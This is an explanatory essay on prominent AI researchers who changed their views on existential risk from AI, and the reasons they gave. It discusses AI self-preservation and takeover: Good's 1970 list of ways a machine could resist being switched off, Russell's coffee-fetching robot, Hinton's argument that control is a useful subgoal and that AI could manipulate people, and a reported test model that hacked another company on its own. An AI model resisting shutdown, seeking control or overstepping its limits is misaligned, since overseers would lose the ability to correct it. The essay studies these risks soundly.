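# AI scientists who changed their minds about existential risk, and the reasons they gave

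## What does it mean to change one's mind about existential risk from AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Philosophers and a small group of researchers had argued about it for years. After 2022, several scientists whose work underlies modern AI said publicly that they had come to take it far more seriously. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks (programs, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from examples). Another is Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A few researchers came to take the risk less seriously, and many equally eminent ones did not change their minds.

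A person can worry about AI for several separate reasons, though newspapers tend to report a change of mind as a single switch from calm to alarm. We need to define the terms before we can say what a given scientist changed their mind about.

### The terms

In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The damage must be permanent, so Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Extinction meets the definition, and so would survival under machines that people could never again overrule.

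Most of the recent changes of mind followed the arrival of large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Human-level AI is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A timeline is a person's estimate of when either will arrive.

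Misalignment is the tendency of a system to pursue goals its makers did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio, who chairs the report, is one of the scientists whose change of mind is in question, but these definitions are fairly standard. A system can escape its restrictions without meeting the definition of loss of control. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company on its own, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That is a serious failure, but it is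 not loss of control so long as people can still shut the system down.

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The figure is hard to interpret because speakers often don't say which outcomes they count, by what date, or whether they are assuming that someone builds human-level AI. In a single answer in 2024, Hinton put the risk above 50% based on his own view, and at 10 to 20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

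### Five beliefs that come apart

The most careful attempt to take the worry to pieces predates ChatGPT. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises, all dated to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power over people would gain them.
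2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

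Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and reached an overall estimate of about 5%. Others have since divided the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats the timeline as a separate precondition, while *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the premises as unconditional claims and notes that they can be challenged in many ways.

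Scientists talking to reporters are seldom this exact. Five beliefs are enough to sort most of what they say:

- Human-level AI is near.
- AI will go well beyond people.
- It may have goals that we did not intend.
- We could not stop it.
- One ought to speak or act now.

The last is a judgement about conduct, but the other four are claims of fact, and it matters which of them a person has changed their mind about. Suppose someone gives each of the four a 50% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold. The chance of all four together is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If ChatGPT then persuades this person that human-level AI is 90% likely within the period, and nothing else changes, the product becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11%. The total has nearly doubled, although the person's views about machine goals and human control are the same as before. Carlsmith's own estimate rose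 by a similar amount, to above 10% by May 2022. The note announcing the new figure gives no breakdown, so it doesn't show which premise had changed.

People hold these beliefs in odd combinations. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and understanding its argument about misalignment. He carried on as before because he thought the problem was far in the future. Hinton, the New Statesman reports, had thought that the mathematical method behind these systems, which improves a network by many small corrections, could not surpass the human brain. Someone can hold that view and still expect very capable machines quite soon.

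"Human level" is also a less definite threshold than it seems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. On that view, a person could grow more worried without changing their timeline for human-level AI.

The two ideas people most often conflate are unintended goals and loss of control. The usual link between them is a subgoal, something a system seeks because it helps with its main goal. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Carlsmith's argument depends on this step. But each can occur without the other. Bengio and colleagues describe an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack him, which nobody had intended but which involved no loss of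 control. They also point out that a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, so the goal would be intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could even lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

A belief about the facts also doesn't settle what to do. Bengio retells a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who discussed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. A similar disagreement arose in the AI industry in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it was gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there,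 responded that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

### The usual view before 2022

Before ChatGPT, AI researchers commonly believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that work on its dangers could wait. Bengio, who shared this view, has described the reasoning behind it. Existing systems were so much less capable than people that researchers found it hard to feel threatened by them. They expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. They also thought that human-level AI was so distant that it would probably work quite differently from existing methods, so nobody could design safety mechanisms for it yet.

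The old view relied heavily on the argument about safety mechanisms, which assumed both that human-level AI was far off and that it would require new methods. If it could grow out of methods already in use, researchers could have started on its safety at once, however long the wait. Large language models cast doubt on both assumptions by suggesting that human-level AI was closer than expected and that existing methods, with more computing power, might get most of the way there.

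Bengio was recalling his own past views after changing his mind, and his recollection alone doesn't show how common those views were. He does say that many colleagues still held these arguments when he wrote in 2023. Other evidence suggests that "centuries" was at the cautious end of opinion. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, said that most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the end of this century.

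The argument for worrying was also well known. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI might prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as a best-seller. Some of its readers accepted that such systems could be decades off but concluded that safety research should start immediately because the problem was so hard. Many of the researchers who put the matter aside before 2022 had met the argument and judged that it could wait. When they later changed their minds, something other than first hearing of the idea must have moved them.

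### What counts as a documented change

A change of mind is well documented when there is an earlier statement on record, a later statement that differs from it on the same point, and a reason in the person's own words. Few cases have all three. Carlsmith's has two dated estimates, but the note that raises the figure gives no reason. Bengio's has a dated announcement and a reason. *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (2023), a page of online notes by Andy Matuschak, reports that on 5 April 2023 Bengio said an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion, and that a year earlier he probably would not have signed a letter calling for a pause. He was describing a capability surprise, in which a system does something that an observer had expected to be impossible or decades away. However, the details of what he believed before come mainly from his own later recollection.

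The test also excludes many statements that are taken as changes of mind. Hubinger's figure shows what he thought in September 2026, but not what he thought earlier. The same is true of the estimate attributed to Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), a tabloid article, reports that he puts the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. Either man may have changed his mind, but a high estimate alone does not show that he did.

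Hindsight is the most obvious weakness of even good testimony. A person who now thinks the danger is real has reason to remember their old self as complacent, and to credit one vivid cause for what may have been a gradual change. Bengio says his views shifted slowly over the winter and spring of 2023, and warns that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. Where a statement from the time exists, it is better evidence than a later memory.

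Feelings also make the record harder to interpret, because they don't always change when beliefs do. Bengio says that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually without digesting what it meant for him and his career. Some reported changes of mind may therefore be old beliefs that have begun to distress the people who hold them. Beliefs can also change before feelings do. In 2023, after announcing his change of mind, Hinton told his Cambridge audience that he still could not take the danger seriously on an emotional level.

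News reports can also make it hard to tell what a scientist said or changed their mind about. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried, reports that Hinton had recently changed his views about the reasoning capabilities of computer systems. That is a claim about what the machines can do, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a claim about extinction. The quotations are not always exact either. Hinton wishes he had a nice simple solution "for this" in Fortune's copy of the story, and one "I could push" in the Courthouse News copy. The difference is unimportant here, but both versions are in quotation marks and at least one of them is wrong.

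Headlines can exaggerate a scientist's doubts. On 31 May 2023 the BBC published the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work", and Fortune (2023) repeated the claim. Bengio denies ever saying this. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around the idea that their work did good. He was asking himself whether the direction of his research still fitted his values, but the headline presented this as a judgment on his life's work.

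Famous scientists are a small and unusual sample. AI Impacts reasonably argues in *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* that they are worth listening to, since they often understand the technology best and may know what is happening inside the industry. It also acknowledges that surveys give a more representative picture of the field.

The table lists the main moves toward concern after ChatGPT. It includes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose p(doom) rose from about 20% to over 80% in two years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that argues for alarm, reproduces his statement. Hofstadter's entry is the least settled because his best-known words from 2023, that he finds AI terrifying and thinks about it practically all the time, don't show which of his beliefs changed.

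| Name | Year | Belief that moved | Evidence of the earlier view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023 | AI will go well beyond people | His own recollection, in the New Statesman |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Human-level AI is near; one ought to act now | His own recollection, in Bengio; his remark of April 2023, in Andy Matuschak's notes |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 2023 | Unclear from his best-known words, which express dread | None in those words, as Andy Matuschak's notes give them |
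| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | Overall p(doom); no single belief named | His own recollection, in If Anyone Builds It |

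## Which eminent scientists changed their minds before ChatGPT?

Everyone in that table changed their mind in 2023, when ChatGPT was already in wide use. At least two eminent scientists had done so years earlier. One was the British statistician I. J. Good, who died in 2009. The other was the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book Bengio read in draft. Neither can have been reacting to a chatbot, so their cases help to show what else can change an expert's mind.

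### I. J. Good

During the Second World War, Good broke German ciphers with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where he also worked with Colossus, one of the first large electronic computers. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His term means much the same as superintelligence.

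The paper is best known for its argument that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat points out that later writers usually leave out both this proviso and the opening sentence about survival.

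The explosion depends on improvements not becoming much harder to find. If each machine is 10% better than its designer, the fiftieth machine is more than a hundred times better than the person who started the process. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement levels off at about 21%. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that there might be a limit of this kind, because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, but he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He thought the hard part came at the beginning. Once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

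In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award. The organisers asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person, and his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that we were lemmings.

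Good didn't explain how competition leads to a takeover. Presumably he meant that each country would fear being second, so none would wait even if waiting would be safer for all of them. This is a big change from 1962, when he expected the machines themselves to settle the rivalry. He wrote then that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. He considered this a possible route to world government and wanted the United Nations to control the resulting machine.

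However, Good had known about the danger all along. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, quotes several of his later passages. In 1970 Good explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off:

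1. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, and that they be well paid.
2. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots.
3. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

Good concluded that we must watch the machines' motivation, as we should watch that of politicians. He also proposed an association to study the question, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea. That was a fair criticism of the famous 1965 passage, but not of what Good wrote five years later.

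In the 1998 note, which Barrat calls a U-turn, Good reversed his verdict but kept most of the beliefs behind it. He had thought since 1959 that machines would go far beyond people and that their goals might turn out badly. He seems to have lost his confidence that people could control the outcome. As late as 1982 he was still willing to consider building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. His alarm did not come from a sense that the machines were close, as his predicted date of 1978 had passed twenty years earlier.

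This case does well by the standard of the previous section, because the earlier statement is in print, the later one revises the same sentence, and Good gave the reason in his own words. But the reason is very short and doesn't explain the timing, since competition between states was at least as fierce in 1965 as in 1998. One guess is that the end of the Cold War removed the emergency for which Good had wanted the machine and left him with only the risks. He described no event that changed his mind, and he stated his new view cautiously, using the word "suspects".

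A long interview from December 1993 doesn't show when Good changed his mind. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he said that two things had prompted the 1965 paper: the Perceptron, an early neural network he had evaluated for IBM, and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb. He did not mention any danger, and Banks did not ask about it. Nobody read out the 1998 note at the award ceremony, and Barrat thinks that Pendleton was probably the only other person who knew it existed.

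### Stuart Russell

Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the question to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, which confuses them. Russell thought one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question. They had always aimed to build machines at least as intelligent as people, but had given little thought to what would happen if they succeeded.

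He had therefore been asking the question for nearly two decades before he treated it as urgent. By the textbook's third edition in 2010, he writes, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but most were outside the field. By 2013 he was convinced that the question belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity. He first presented this view publicly that November, to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He told them that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. There would be pandemonium, he said, yet the prospect of superintelligent machines had produced hardly any response.

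In April 2014 Russell repeated the warning in a Huffington Post article written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He says that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his field was a potential risk to humanity. In January 2015 he helped write the research agenda that accompanied an open letter on keeping AI beneficial.

Russell came to think that the problem was more important and that he ought to speak about it. He did not think that superintelligence was about to arrive. In *Human Compatible* he gives a timeline of something like eighty years, and notes that this is more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He says when he became convinced, but doesn't identify a result or a conversation that convinced him. AI was progressing quickly in those years, especially at recognising images, and this may have influenced him. But his argument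 in the book is about how researchers design AI systems, and it would apply whether superintelligence were ten years away or eighty.

### The fixed-objective argument

Russell begins with what he calls the standard model of AI. People give a machine an objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve that objective. But people are bad at saying what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too.

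A more capable machine makes this worse. Russell put the point mathematically in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. When a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly with the objective. *Human Compatible* gives the example of a future machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. Nobody has told the machine that oxygen matters, so it finds a chemical reaction that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

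Russell argues that a machine would have a reason to stop people from turning it off if they noticed the mistake, because staying switched on is a subgoal of almost any fixed objective. This requires no fear of death or survival instinct. Even a robot whose only job is to fetch the coffee can work out that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Good's machine of 1970 resisted its operators in much the same way, but Russell explains why a machine would do so.

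He also proposes a remedy, which makes the role of the fixed objective clearer. The machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, be uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. *Human Compatible* illustrates this with a robot that is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. The robot thinks that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value in between equally likely. It has three options:

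- **Book at once.** The average value is +10.
- **Switch itself off.** The value is 0.
- **Propose the booking and let her decide.** There is a 60% chance that she wants it, in which case it is worth +30 on average. Otherwise she switches the robot off, for a value of 0. The average is 0.6 × 30, or +18.

The robot does best by letting her decide, because she has information that it lacks. It is willing to accept correction only because it is uncertain. If it were certain that the booking was worth +10, asking her could not improve the result, and any chance that she would refuse would lower the value the robot expects from asking.

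The calculation assumes that the owner knows her own interests and acts on them. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that is confident enough in its own judgement may do better by ignoring her. Russell accepts that this makes the remedy incomplete.

A sceptic can also question how often the problem would arise. The argument is strongest for a machine that pursues one objective without limit and can overcome the people in its way, and engineers might never build one. Russell thinks weaker versions already exist. He argues that social media recommendation algorithms, which aim to maximise clicks, have learned to make users more predictable by changing what they want. This is plausible, but he infers it more from how such algorithms work than from measurements.

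### Why did so few follow?

Good and Russell both came to this view before ChatGPT, and in 2014 Douglas Hofstadter told engineers at Google that the progress of AI alarmed him too. But most of the field did not come to share their view. In 2016 a panel of leading researchers, convened for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, reported that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher, had compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

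Both responses are mainly about time. Someone could accept every step of Russell's argument and still think there are decades to deal with the problem. Russell disagrees, writing that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. As for Mars, he thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what anyone would breathe.

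I think Russell is right that a distant danger can justify early work, especially when nobody knows how long the work will take. But this reply is less persuasive to someone who held the usual view of the time, that human-level AI would need new methods, because nobody could predict when those methods would arrive the way an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path.

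## Why did Geoffrey Hinton change his mind?

Like many researchers, Geoffrey Hinton thought there was plenty of time. For most of his career he regarded the brain as the best learning machine. He considered artificial neural networks poor imitations of it and expected them to improve as engineers made them more like brains. In an interview for The Spectator's *We may be history* (2023), he said that for 49 of his 50 years working on the subject, he had believed brains were better.

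He also thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off. He told the New York Times that he had expected them to take "30 to 50 years or even longer", according to the German broadcaster DW. The journalist Joshua Rothman, who stayed with Hinton while writing a profile of him, recalls that Hinton had once thought it might take a hundred years to get as far as ChatGPT (*Geoffrey Hinton*, WNYC Studios radio programme, November 2023).

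### What he said in 2015

These are all memories from 2023, but a 2015 New Yorker article on Nick Bostrom recorded Hinton's views at the time. After giving the keynote speech at a conference at the Royal Society in London, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He said he was in the hopeless camp, because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

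When the magazine's reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, he said, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control something smarter than themselves. He used the same example of the mother and baby in 2023, and *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on a more recent podcast interview, quotes him asking much the same question. He changed his mind about how soon such machines would arrive and how good they could be. He told The Spectator that he had always "kind of ignored" the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity, which was easy while he thought it was at least half a century away. His remark about 2070 is better evidence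 of his old timeline than anything he said in 2023, because he made it before he changed his mind and had to explain why.

### The analogue computer

In his last few years at Google, Hinton tried to make machines that were more like brains. A digital computer stores the strength of each connection in a neural network as a number, called a weight, so any other computer can load the same weights and run the same network. In a brain, the strengths are physical features of the connections. Hinton wanted to build chips that worked in this analogue way and learned by changing how easily electricity flowed through their circuits. According to Rothman's New Yorker profile, which Scanlan reprints with notes, the attraction was low power use. Such a system might run on thirty watts, about as much as a brain uses, instead of a megawatt.

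The drawback is that nobody could copy what an analogue chip had learned, because no two chips would be exactly alike and the weights of one would be useless in another. Hinton called this mortal computing. Each machine would "have to go to school", as he put it, and its knowledge would disappear when the hardware failed.

The chips also needed a way to learn. Digital networks use backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network to work out how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections slightly. This requires an accurate description of how the network behaves, which is not available for an analogue chip. Hinton designed substitutes that worked in small networks, but backpropagation outperformed them as the networks grew. He has recalled wondering whether his designs were really at fault. By early 2023 he had come to suspect that the digital method was better,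 perhaps even better than whatever the brain uses.

This was unusual evidence, because few researchers had spent years trying to make the alternative work. But Hinton's failure to find a good analogue procedure doesn't show that none exists, and the brain is an analogue system that learns very well.

### PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Meanwhile, language models were doing things Hinton had not expected. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, could explain why a joke was funny. Hinton told The Spectator that this shocked him and that he concluded it "might just be a much better form of intelligence".

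He had a similar experience with ChatGPT. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and he considered replying that "Fox News is an oxy moron". He asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, and it said the line implied that Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Rothman writes that Hinton was astonished, although the system had needed a hint.

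Hinton also gave a puzzle to GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023. In the puzzle, the rooms in a house are blue, white or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

Hinton takes such answers as evidence that the models understand what they read. He argues that a system cannot be really good at predicting the next word unless it understands the words before it, so training it to predict forces it to understand. A sceptic could reply that the models may have been trained on similar jokes and puzzles. The essay *Thoughts on Hinton* accepts his account of how the systems work, but objects that what he means by words such as "intelligence" and "self-awareness" is far from what most people mean. But a system that can reliably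 solve hard problems could do a lot of harm whether or not we call what it does understanding.

It is difficult to say exactly when Hinton changed his mind. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views (Fortune, 2023), and he has dated the change to the beginning of that year. But Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that he at first considered the new language systems powerful but inferior to people, and that this began to change in 2022. Perhaps the models unsettled him in 2022 and his trouble with analogue computing then suggested an explanation. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, in October 2023 he cited both the rapid progress of language models and the advantage that digital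 systems gain from copying themselves and sharing information.

Hinton left Google in May 2023. Fortune reported that he resigned specifically to share his concerns, but he gave The Spectator several reasons. He was 75 and finding technical work harder. He wanted to praise Google's conduct, and thought he would be more credible from outside. He also thought anyone who works for an organisation censors himself to some extent. An earlier story in Fortune (2023) reported that he had told the New York Times he regretted his life's work. He told The Spectator he didn't really have regrets, because the benefits had looked certain and the risks distant when he chose that work.

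### The argument from copying

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, sets out most of his argument, and his interviews supply the rest:

1. Many computers can run exact copies of the same network.
2. Each copy can learn from different data, and the copies can then pool what they have learned.
3. People cannot do this, because every brain is wired differently.
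4. Digital networks hold far more knowledge than a person does in far fewer connections, so backpropagation may be a better way to learn than the brain's.
5. Digital systems may therefore become much more intelligent than people.
6. A system that pursues goals will form subgoals, and gaining control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal.
7. If a much more intelligent system tried to take control, people probably could not stop it.

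The pooling works by averaging the changes to each weight. Suppose two copies of a network both have a certain weight set at 0.50. Training on its own data would raise the weight by 0.04 in one copy and leave it unchanged in the other. The average change is 0.02, so both copies move to 0.52, and both have learned something from data that only one has seen. Engineers do this for every weight at once, across thousands of copies. In the BBC interview that Fortune quotes, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know a thing as soon as one of them learns it.

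People have no equivalent. Even if Hinton could list the strength of every connection in his brain, the list would be useless to anyone else. He has to put what he knows into words, and the listener has to learn from those.

A network with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. Linguists who compared 17 languages found that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second. Sending the weights at that speed would take roughly 13,000 years. A data-centre link that carries 100 billion bits a second would take less than three minutes.

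The figure of 13,000 years greatly overstates the time needed to convey the useful information. Engineers can often round 16-bit weights to 4 bits with little loss of performance, which alone would cut it to about 3,250 years. More importantly, the copies only need to share what is new. If 10,000 copies each read a different book of 100,000 words, someone reading aloud at 150 words a minute would need about 11 hours for each book. Reading all 10,000 without sleeping would take just under 13 years, about a thousandth of the original figure. Even this may be too high, because a good speaker can leave out what the listener already knows.

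Thirteen years is still far longer than it takes to read one book, so Hinton is right that copying gives digital systems a big advantage. But the pooling he describes happens mainly while developers are training a model. The copies of a chatbot that talk to the public do not normally learn something from one conversation and pass it straight on to the others.

Hinton's point about connections is harder to assess. The human brain has about 100 trillion of them, and he puts GPT-4 at about one trillion. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that such models know a thousand times as much as a person. On these figures, each connection in the model holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain. However, OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, and nobody has a good way to measure how much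 a person knows. Much of what a brain stores never appears in text, such as how to climb stairs or recognise a friend's voice.

The models have also read far more than any person could, and Hinton accepts that this is partly why they know so much. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. Backpropagation may be better than the brain at fitting a lot of knowledge into few connections, but worse at learning from few examples. If so, it isn't obvious which is the better learner overall.

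### Why would it want control?

If digital systems do learn better than brains, they could become more capable than people, but Hinton needs a further premise about their goals to show that they would be dangerous. He separates the two claims in his abstract, writing that *if* a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably could not stop it. He concludes that the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that such systems never want to.

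Rothman asked him why they would. Hinton first repeated the reply of a senior European Commission official, who had asked why they wouldn't. His serious answer was that an AI agent has to form subgoals to be useful, and that it will soon find that more control helps with nearly any goal. Hinton told The Spectator that babies discover this in their high chairs, when they repeatedly drop a spoon to make their mothers pick it up. Russell's coffee-fetching robot prevents people from switching it off for a similar reason.

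I don't think this argument is enough by itself. More power would help most people achieve their goals, but very few attempt a coup, because they care about other things and expect to fail. A system much smarter than everyone else would have less reason to expect failure, so a lot depends on whether it also cared about other things. Hinton thinks nobody knows how to make sure that it would.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees. He told Rothman that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence, and that it will be relatively easy to design systems whose objectives match ours. His point about testosterone doesn't refute the subgoal argument, since a system could seek control simply because control is useful. But that argument doesn't settle how easy it will be to match a system's objectives to ours. Hinton and LeCun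 make opposite predictions about that engineering problem, which nobody has yet solved.

The Spectator's interviewer also asked whether AI systems would necessarily want more power, and Hinton gave a different answer, based on evolution. If there were several human-level systems, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being nice to people might not help it make copies. This would apply even if the designers had given every system harmless goals. But the argument depends on the systems being able to copy themselves without permission. At present people decide which models to copy, and they mostly choose useful ones. Evolution might make a loss of control worse, but it doesn't explain how the loss would begin. In his abstract, Hinton even finds hope in the fact that digital systems did not evolve, because this should make them less prone to religion and war.

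Hinton argues that a dangerous system could persuade people to act for it. This is his reply to those who expect that we could simply unplug such a system or stop it from acting on the world directly. Brown reports his example of a system that has learned about manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. Such persuasion seems plausible for a system much smarter than people, though it would not work if people already distrusted the system and had stopped consulting it.

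Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, raised a gentler objection after Hinton's talk in October 2023. She suggested that the best AI systems might take our side because they found us interesting. People can interest someone smarter than they are, she said, as long as they know something that person doesn't. Elon Musk had similarly suggested to Hinton that the machines would keep people around out of curiosity. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, Hinton called this "a pretty thin thread for existence to hang on". He has a point, because people find chimpanzees interesting, yet chimpanzees have very little control over their own future.

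### His probabilities

In May 2023 Hinton told The Spectator that he didn't want to put a number on the danger. When the interviewer pressed him, he said 50%, based on a principle he loosely attributed to Pascal: if there are two possibilities and you have very little idea what is going on, you should treat them as equally likely.

We learn more from this figure about his uncertainty than about AI. It also depends on how we count the possibilities. Suppose we list three: humanity dies out, it survives under the control of machines, or it survives and keeps control. The same principle gives a one in three chance of extinction and a two in three chance of existential catastrophe.

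In October 2023 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that his best guess was that AI systems would take over, though he hoped he was wrong. He gave no percentage, and a takeover need not mean extinction. In a lecture in January 2024, he told students at the University of Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly, because he was going to die "before the end" (Galchen 2024, *Are We Doomed?*). But the University of Toronto's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* summarises a 2023 interview in which he stressed that it was a time of huge uncertainty and that nobody really knew what would happen.

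Later in 2024 he gave his two estimates, above 50% and 10 to 20%. People sometimes quote only the lower figure, which can make it look as though he had become less worried since 2023. It was lower because he had taken into account that many people he knew were more optimistic than he was, not because he had heard good news about AI. Both methods are reasonable, but only the higher figure reflects his own view of the argument.

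### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like "maternal instincts", so that they would still care about people once they were much smarter than us. The idea came from the example he had used since 2015, of a mother who responds to her baby because she can't bear to hear it cry and cares about its welfare. He had expressed a similar hope in 2023, saying that people might be able to keep AI systems caring more about us than about themselves, but also that they might not.

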